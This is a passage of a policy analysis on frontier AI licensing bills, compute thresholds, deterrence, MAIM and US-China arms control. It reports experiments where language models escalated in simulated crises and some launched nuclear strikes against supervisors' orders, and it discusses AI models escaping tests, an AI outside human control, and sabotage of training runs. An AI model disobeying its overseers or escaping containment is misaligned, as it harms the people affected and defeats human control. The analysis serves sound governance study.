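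Anthropic also decided who counted as a defender. A company will think first of large technology firms and its own customers, and a small foreign water utility has no way to appeal if it is left out. The executive order partly addresses this by directing the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also gives the government a say in choosing trusted partners, which could extend access to more defenders or steer it to the government's own favourites.

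### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial bills on frontier AI, and none had become law. Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that Senate negotiators were drafting another bill in September that would also have overridden state AI laws. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three newer bills overrides stronger state laws.

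All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how a model comes under the rules and in who examines it. The table's details on the FRONTIER Act come from the July text, which the bill's sponsor has since revised.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
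| Trigger | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for bigger companies | Release of an advanced model | Deployment of a frontier model, inside or outside the company |
| Who examines models | Licensed private organisations | Independent private organisations | Government evaluators working inside companies |
| Power to block | Emergency orders of 45 or 90 days | No release without approval | The commerce secretary can block release or order an emergency halt |
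| Start | Main rules due within 180 days, company safety plans within a year | None reported | Emergency halts almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

Only the MONITOR Act would be a full licensing law, because a developer would need approval for every advanced model before releasing it. Schiff announced it on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

The FRONTIER Act mostly lets a developer proceed unless someone finds a serious danger. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the July version, which let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack with no meaningful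 human oversight. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final order would last 90 and could be renewed only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The maximum fine is $10 million per violation per day, so a company that ignored a provisional order for its full 45 days could owe $450 million for one continuing violation.

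This procedure would address many of the complaints about the June export letter, which gave no reasons and had no expiry date. The July text also made these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A future commerce secretary might avoid that limit by giving a different reason, such as the risk that a foreign military intelligence service would get the model.

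The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, as it would require models to meet government safety standards and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. CAISI, the government's AI testing body, could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, presents the bill as a minimum that states could build on. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the text.

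Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month wait the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. If open-weight models stay only months behind the best closed ones, then well before most of the bill's measures start, they will match the best closed models from the day it passed. The emergency power would cover part of the gap, but officials would use it without the inspectors and standards that the rest of the bill provides.

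It is also uncertain whether these bills will pass. The July FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows it pending in committee. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July bill, has not joined the revised version. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Maloy. Like the Remote Access Security Act, all three bills lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

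### Thresholds that age

A computing threshold is attractive because officials can apply it before a model exists. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision often used for training, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in practice, or 4 × 10¹⁴. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days, which is a little over three months on 30,000 chips. A company would struggle to hide a project of that size from its electricity supplier, though a stolen copy of the model's weights would be easy to hide.

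The threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today, and that number halves every year. After two years it would take 7.5 × 10²⁵, and a company could build a model with the same ability without triggering the law. A developer that trains its model on a stronger model's answers may need even fewer operations.

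The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) handles this badly. It tells the regulator to consider more efficient algorithms and hardware when reviewing the threshold, but only lets it raise the threshold. Raising it makes sense for sparing harmless models as computing gets cheaper, but does nothing about dangerous models that need less computing than before.

Congress could let the regulator raise or lower the threshold and use it only to choose which models to test. The test results would then determine which models need a licence. A developer whose model is below the threshold would still have to tell the regulator if its own tests found a listed ability, and the regulator would depend on that developer's honesty.

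### Secret criteria

Under the executive order, the government measures capability directly but keeps the measure secret. Developers therefore cannot tell in advance whether their models will qualify, and journalists cannot check whether officials treat similar models alike. The government can share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so officials decide whether to disclose them.

There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret from the public. A published list of the hacking tasks that worry the NSA would show attackers what to try, and would let developers train a model to do badly on exactly those tasks. But a licensing authority could still publish the abilities it tests for and the level that requires a licence, give each developer its own results, and let judges with security clearance see the rest.

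### Incumbents and their regulators

Companies that already have powerful models may welcome a licence that newcomers cannot afford. A large developer can spread the cost of lawyers, auditors and months of delay over billions of dollars in revenue. OpenAI's early support for licensing raised this suspicion, as did a bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in 2026. After Politico published the draft in October, Hashim argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic had promised to revise the bill.

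That draft is evidence that a company tried to weaken a law, which is a different danger from a law that keeps out its rivals. Legislators can reduce the cost to newcomers by exempting small firms. The July FRONTIER Act applied its safety-plan and audit duties only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed organisation to assess them continuously. Such exemptions would also cover the company in the grid case if it had spent little on building its model.

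The examiners may also become too close to the companies. A private organisation that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis. The July text made independence from the industry a condition of the organisations' licences and called for the Government Accountability Office to report on that independence every year.

Government evaluators avoid the problem of fees but need people and money. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that a check before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. It adds that, because there are roughly five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. The July FRONTIER Act gave little sign of such capacity. *The FRONTIER Act barely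 creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions created the official responsible for nearly all the rules.

The Atomic Energy Commission shows the risk of giving a regulator conflicting duties. It was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and making it safe, and critics came to believe that it was putting promotion first. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave its licensing work to a separate regulator. All three bills would put the new authority in the Commerce Department, which also exists to promote American business.

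### Models that nobody releases

A release licence does not cover a model that its developer keeps in-house. The developer can still use the model to write software or run research, employees can misuse it, and spies can steal it. An internal-only research model took part in the Hugging Face break-in before the question of releasing it arose.

Under the executive order, a developer can ask about a model that is still under development, but the 30-day period leads up to a planned release, so it can't be set for a company that doesn't plan one. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement also depends on release. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September asked that models be examined before both internal and external deployment.

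Several other proposals would at least require reports. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft Great American AI Act, under which large developers would confidentially report catastrophic risks from models they use internally, much as some state laws already require. The July FRONTIER Act included a similar reporting duty and allowed emergency orders against internal use. The SAFE AI Act would go further and require government evaluators to test a model before its developer deployed it internally.

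Even that test comes after training, when the model already exists and someone could steal it. The test can also be dangerous, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Nuclear law avoids the equivalent problem by requiring a permit before anyone builds a reactor. For AI, this would mean approving the training run, the security of the building and the isolation of the computers used for testing. Officials would have to decide without knowing what the model will be able to do, so they would probably approve most runs and attach conditions. Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to this, because it would let CAISI limit growth in capabilities.

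### Foreign developers and the army's own model

American licensing would reach some foreign companies. The July FRONTIER Act covered any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which probably includes a Chinese company that sells American customers remote access to its models. The government could fine that company or keep it out of American data centres. It could do little about a foreign laboratory that publishes its weights and does no business in America.

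The 1946 Atomic Energy Act is a discouraging precedent. It kept American nuclear secrets even from Britain, which had worked on the wartime bomb, yet the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain did in 1952. Licensing did keep private Americans from building bombs, and an AI licence could similarly reduce the danger from domestic laboratories, which have most of the strongest models. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how defenders use it.

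A licensing authority would find it harder to control its own government's use of a model. The July FRONTIER Act excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. If the company in the grid case were American, officials could stop it from releasing the model to criminals or require it to protect the weights better, but they could not treat the US Army's lawful use of the model against a foreign grid as a catastrophic risk under the act. The army's interest in the model would also be a reason to let the company keep it.

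## Deterrence and arms control between states

A government's licence does little to protect a foreign country from that government's own army. The foreign country in the grid case has to protect itself in other ways, either by threatening to retaliate or by negotiating limits and checking that the other side keeps them.

### When a threat of retaliation is enough

In the simplest model of deterrence by punishment, a threat works when

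*p* × *C* > *B*

where *p* is the chance of retaliation, *C* is what retaliation would cost the attacker, and *B* is what the attacker would gain. Suppose that blacking out a neighbour is worth 20 to an attacker, in arbitrary units, and that retaliation would cost it 100. The threat then works only if *p* is above 0.2.

The victim must identify the attacker and then decide to respond before it can retaliate. If the chance of attribution is 0.5 and the chance of a response after attribution is 0.3, the probability of retaliation, *p*, is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The attacker's expected loss is then 0.15 × 100 = 15, which is less than its gain of 20, so deterrence fails even though the loss from retaliation would be five times the gain.

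Fairly small improvements can restore deterrence. Raising the chance of attribution to 0.7 gives a *p* of 0.21, which is just enough. Better defences also help. If only 70% of attacks succeed, the expected gain falls to 14, which is below the expected cost of 15. Deterrence depends on the attacker's estimates of these numbers, which may be wrong. The model assumes that an attacker loses nothing by waiting, which is false for a government that thinks its rival is about to overtake it.

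AI could change every term. Generous and colleagues worry that it will produce attacks that are very hard to trace, or disinformation that hides who was responsible. Hugging Face, for example, learned who was behind its 2026 break-in when OpenAI came forward, which a hostile state would not do. Anthropic could attribute the 2025 espionage campaign to a Chinese group partly because the attackers had used Anthropic's own service. An attacker that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves the developer no record of what it did.

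A response is also less certain when nobody knows which acts warrant one, and Generous and colleagues note that states' red lines on AI are unclear. The cost *C* is a problem for a government that wants to retaliate with software, because it has to convince its opponent that the threat is real. A missile test does this without disabling the missile. But if an army shows a neighbour how it would enter the neighbour's grid, engineers there can close the gap. The model in the grid case may therefore be more useful for a surprise attack than for deterrence.

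The gain *B* could also rise. Generous and colleagues suggest that a lead of several months in AI might bring a massive strategic advantage. If a successful attack secured such a lead and raised *B* from 20 to 60, *p* would have to be above 0.6.

### AI and nuclear stability

Nuclear deterrence can work even when retaliation is far from certain, because the attacker's loss from retaliation, *C*, is enormous. If an attacker would lose 10,000 units from the destruction of several of its cities and gain 20 from the attack, a 0.2% chance of retaliation makes its expected loss equal to its gain. Nuclear states therefore try to guarantee that some of their weapons would survive a first strike, mainly by hiding them in submarines or on mobile launchers.

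AI might help an attacker find nuclear-armed submarines and mobile launchers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) raises the possibility of a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, and of AI that locates every mobile launcher. It offers no evidence that either is close. An attacker would need to find nearly all of the weapons. If it has a 90% chance of finding each of ten launchers, and the chances are independent, it has a 35% chance of finding all ten (0.9¹⁰). At 99% each, that rises to 90%, so a modest improvement in detection could matter a great deal. The chances may also not be independent, because one flaw in how a country hides its launchers could expose them all at once.

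Past experience suggests that mobile missile launchers are difficult to find. In 1991, American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks without a confirmed kill. Satellites are much better now, and AI can search their images faster than analysts can. But AI cannot find a launcher that was in a tunnel when the satellite passed, or a submarine whose sound the sensors did not pick up, so better sensors probably matter at least as much as better models.

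Attacks on command systems are a second danger, because surviving missiles are useless if nobody can order their launch. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the Pentagon's plan to connect its forces across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace includes nuclear command, control and communications. More connections can give commanders better information, but they give attackers more ways in. Public evidence about AI's ability to attack these systems is indirect. GPT-6 Astra failed against fully hardened targets, and no published test covers a nuclear command network. Even an unfounded fear of such attacks can be dangerous, because a government that doubts its orders will get through may let local commanders launch without them.

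The third danger is that AI speeds up decisions. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so leaders already have very little time. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An officer in his position would be under pressure to agree if software turned such a warning into a recommended strike within seconds.

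Fujimoto and Benz describe two sets of experiments on how language models behave in such crises. In a 2024 study, five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played national leaders in simulated conflicts. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and that stronger reasoning did not prevent this. All these models are now old, and a model may behave differently in a real crisis than in one it recognizes as a game. The experiments are a good reason to keep chatbots away from launch decisions, but they do not measure the risk from an AI adviser that an officer can overrule.

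AI could also make nuclear war less likely. A system that compared satellite, radar and seismic data might have shown Petrov's superiors sooner that no missiles were coming.

### Promises to keep humans in control

Several nuclear states have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions. The United States, Britain and France did so jointly in 2022. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls this agreement the most significant result of the two countries' AI talks up to then. A defence law passed in December 2024 made it US policy to require human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

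These are policy statements, and no inspector checks whether states follow them. The nuclear powers have also resisted stronger texts. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

The 2024 agreement had no expiry date, but its present status is unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two leaders agreed at their November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but being "involved" is weaker than being in control, since an officer who approves a list of 300 targets is involved in each strike. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for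 continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to stay under human control, but it records no agreement on the subject and does not mention nuclear weapons.

A promise to leave nuclear launch decisions to people may provide less protection than it seems to, even if both sides keep it. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that a few officers in a bunker could launch the country's missiles if its leaders were dead. The officers would have made the final decision, but with almost no information apart from what the system gave them.

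### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to apply deterrence earlier, to the building of the most powerful AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that built it might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate its rivals. Either way, the rivals have a reason to stop the project.

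*Superintelligence Strategy* warns especially of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI takes over AI research completely. It describes a hypothetical AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up research only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year.

They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). It depends on three premises:

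1. **Rivals can see a bid for dominance.** Large data centres show up in satellite images, and spies can learn much of the rest. The authors think that one unknown flaw in iPhones or the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies.
2. **Rivals can sabotage it.** Insiders could tamper with the training data or weights, and hackers could quietly make the training process work badly. If that failed, a state could attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, or bomb it. Building underground would take three to five times as long, cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still leave the project open to hackers and insiders.
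3. **Both sides know this.** A government that expects sabotage before its project is finished has little reason to start.

Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that MAIM already describes the relationship between the AI superpowers, with no need for lengthy treaty negotiations. To keep it stable, the paper recommends that states agree on which kinds of sabotage are more serious than others, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect enough to tell a dangerous project from a consumer service. It presents MAIM as a temporary standoff that would give states time to develop ways of checking on one another.

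Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) deters mainly by denial, since sabotage stops the builder from getting what it wanted. Suppose superintelligence is worth 1,000 to a government, the project costs 100, and sabotage succeeds with probability *s*. The government gives up only if (1 − *s*) × 1,000 is less than 100, so *s* has to be above 0.9. A greater prize would require more reliable sabotage. Threatening something else the government values, as *Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests, would lower that requirement but bring back the usual risks of retaliation.

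### Criticisms of MAIM

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in August 2025 that rivals cannot see enough of each other's AI work. They can see chips and buildings but not a better algorithm, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised many observers with a strong model that year. A state might miss a real bid for dominance or sabotage a harmless project. Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied that September that deterrence does not require perfect information. They are right, but a rival can learn through espionage only what the developers themselves know. OpenAI's leaders missed the warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in, and a foreign spy reading their messages might have missed them too.

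Critics also object that MAIM lacks a clear red line. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, argued in 2025 that an intelligence recursion is too vague a red line and comes too late. He argued that companies will automate research gradually, and that there may be little time left to act once the last human step disappears. The paper recommends that states define their thresholds and tell each other about them. This is sensible, but it would require the kind of negotiation that MAIM was meant to avoid, and each side would have to reveal what it considers dangerous.

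Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the comparison of MAIM with MAD in March 2025. Under MAD, a state that does nothing stays safe as long as its opponent also does nothing, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first, in peacetime, to stop something that has not yet harmed it. Hendrycks and colleagues would limit the danger by starting with covert sabotage, and they think bombing is probably unnecessary. But they point out that training runs are unpredictable, which helps disguise sabotage as an ordinary fault. A government that knows this may mistake a real fault for sabotage. A Tsinghua University expert quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina raises the related concern that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other.

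The last criticism is that developers could spread their computing over many sites and store copies of the weights elsewhere, so sabotage would only delay them. The authors reply that large data centres still hold most AI computing power, and they expect inspections to matter more if that changes. They cite the Stuxnet computer worm as a model for sabotage. It wrecked about a thousand centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium. After the bombing of 2025, international inspectors no longer knew where the most dangerous material was. An attack on an AI project could similarly drive it into hiding, and weights are much easier to move than uranium.

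Other security experts want governments to do almost the opposite of what MAIM requires. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would most improve AI security. A national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first in importance. Some of the paper's contributors work for firms that could profit from its recommendations, but few governments would disagree with the goal of deterring theft and sabotage. If both superpowers succeeded, neither could count on being able to sabotage the other's AI assets.

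It is plausible that frightened states will try to sabotage one another's AI projects, as MAIM predicts. The claim that this would create stability is much less convincing, because the evidence for MAIM's first premise is weak and both sides have good reason to undermine the second.

### Deterring a company

A government can deter a company at home more easily than it can deter another state, because it knows where the company is and can fine it, close it or imprison its managers. As with states, the expected penalty must exceed the gain from a breach. The EU can fine an AI developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. If the chance of that fine is 50%, the expected cost is $150 million, and a breach worth more than that is still profitable. The company's owners also can't lose more than their investment, so they may accept a small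 chance of a catastrophe that would cost the public a thousand times the company's value. The threat of prison gives managers a further reason to avoid that risk.

Foreign governments have weaker tools, such as sanctions, arrest warrants and sabotage. In the grid case, the foreign government could threaten the company to make it stop serving the army. The company could comply, because it keeps the weights on its own computers. But its own government could then compel it to resume, and the company would probably fear that government more. The company's data centre could become a lawful target in a war, which makes a foreign threat more frightening but also more likely to escalate a dispute.

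### An AI outside human control

Deterrence requires an opponent that notices a threat, weighs the consequences and changes its behaviour. Generous and colleagues doubt that an AI outside human control would do this. Such a system might have copies on many machines, so destroying one would do it little harm, and it has no territory, population or bank account for a government to threaten. They consider this kind of AI unlikely in the near term.

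An AI that pursued goals might still respond to incentives, such as the threat of losing computing power it needed to achieve them. But the threat could work only if the people making it knew what the AI wanted, and the AI believed they would leave it alone if it complied. Nobody can currently establish either condition with confidence.

Denial is more promising because it does not depend on the AI's motives. A model cannot use an account that engineers have closed or a network they have physically disconnected. Generous and colleagues recommend studying potentially dangerous models on isolated machines and training teams to respond if one escapes. They also want better secrecy, since developers currently train models on public texts that explain how to detect misbehaving AI. MAIM instead aims to deter people from building an AI they might lose control of.

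### What arms control needs

An arms control treaty is easier to enforce when it limits something countable and inspectors can get close enough to count it and discover cheating before it brings a decisive advantage. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for inspections at missile bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

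Good measurements can solve verification problems that look hopeless. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors used a detector that could tell the missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off. No instrument can similarly determine what an AI model can do from its weights. Researchers are trying to work this out by examining models' internal structure, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods are too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

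They add, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, that AI development moves much faster than diplomacy. They suggest it may be too early for arms control, and that states could start with confidence-building measures, which reduce mistrust through openness without setting limits.

### Counting chips

Advanced chips are the part of AI most like uranium because they are physical objects that few companies can make, and large numbers of them need buildings and power lines that satellites can see. Hendrycks and colleagues would require sellers to get a licence for every high-end chip and owners to report every time they move one. Tamper-evident cameras would show that the chips were still in place, and software built into the chips could estimate their location from signal delays. Inspectors would also confirm that chips declared obsolete by their owners had been destroyed.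 Export rules already restrict some shipments, but a treaty would also have to count chips that never cross a border.

Inspectors who know where a state's chips are still need a way to check what the chips are used for. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a partial solution. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on, and the developer would later have to show inspectors a training record that explained those snapshots. Inspectors could rerun small parts of the training to check the record. They would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a secret project used 1% of the declared chips, checking 300 chosen at random would find at least one of the project's chips about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The method covers only declared chips, so a state could still cheat with hidden ones.

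A treaty also needs a minimum size below which inspectors can ignore a computer. In November 2025 MIRI researchers proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring every cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 16 chips would take about five years to reach that limit:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

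Such a low limit would make a secret run very slow, but it would also ban the training of most modern frontier models, which neither superpower is likely to accept.

Monitoring chips would give states some time to react, because training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes about three months on 30,000 H100s and monthly inspections could catch the project before it finished. Inspections would come too late to catch the training of a model that already exists. The army in the grid case could run its model on chips that inspectors had recorded as hospital equipment, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing than training it. To address this, a treaty would have to check how states use their chips as well as how they train models, which would expose much more commercial and military information.

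Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting an AI inspect a data centre's code and report only whether the operator has complied. This would protect secrets better than human inspectors could, since people remember what they see. But each side would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the inspecting AI, so the problem of verification would remain. They also compare their wider approach to the Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed observation flights over members' territory. The United States left that treaty in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021, so even simple inspection agreements can fail when relations are bad.

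### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have chosen the more modest approach of confidence-building. They held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 and no others for more than two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a new government dialogue.

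The US and China built on this in Washington that September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments that set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

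Before the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in their relations generally. The same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). None of these accounts mentions inspections or limits on chips or models.

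An incident channel could still prevent a war. Suppose an American company's model escaped from a test and entered a Chinese power company's network. A prompt message from Washington might persuade Beijing that this was an accident, especially if it included technical records that Chinese engineers could check. But the company would first have to detect the break-in and tell the US government, and Anthropic took months to find some of its own models' break-ins. The other side also has to answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

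Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support alone will produce "a channel rather than a process". The two governments also need agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and act on what they learn. Joint exercises would be an easy way to begin, since neither side would have to open a data centre to inspectors. Officials could rehearse their response to an escaped model or suspected sabotage and learn what evidence each side would need to believe the other.
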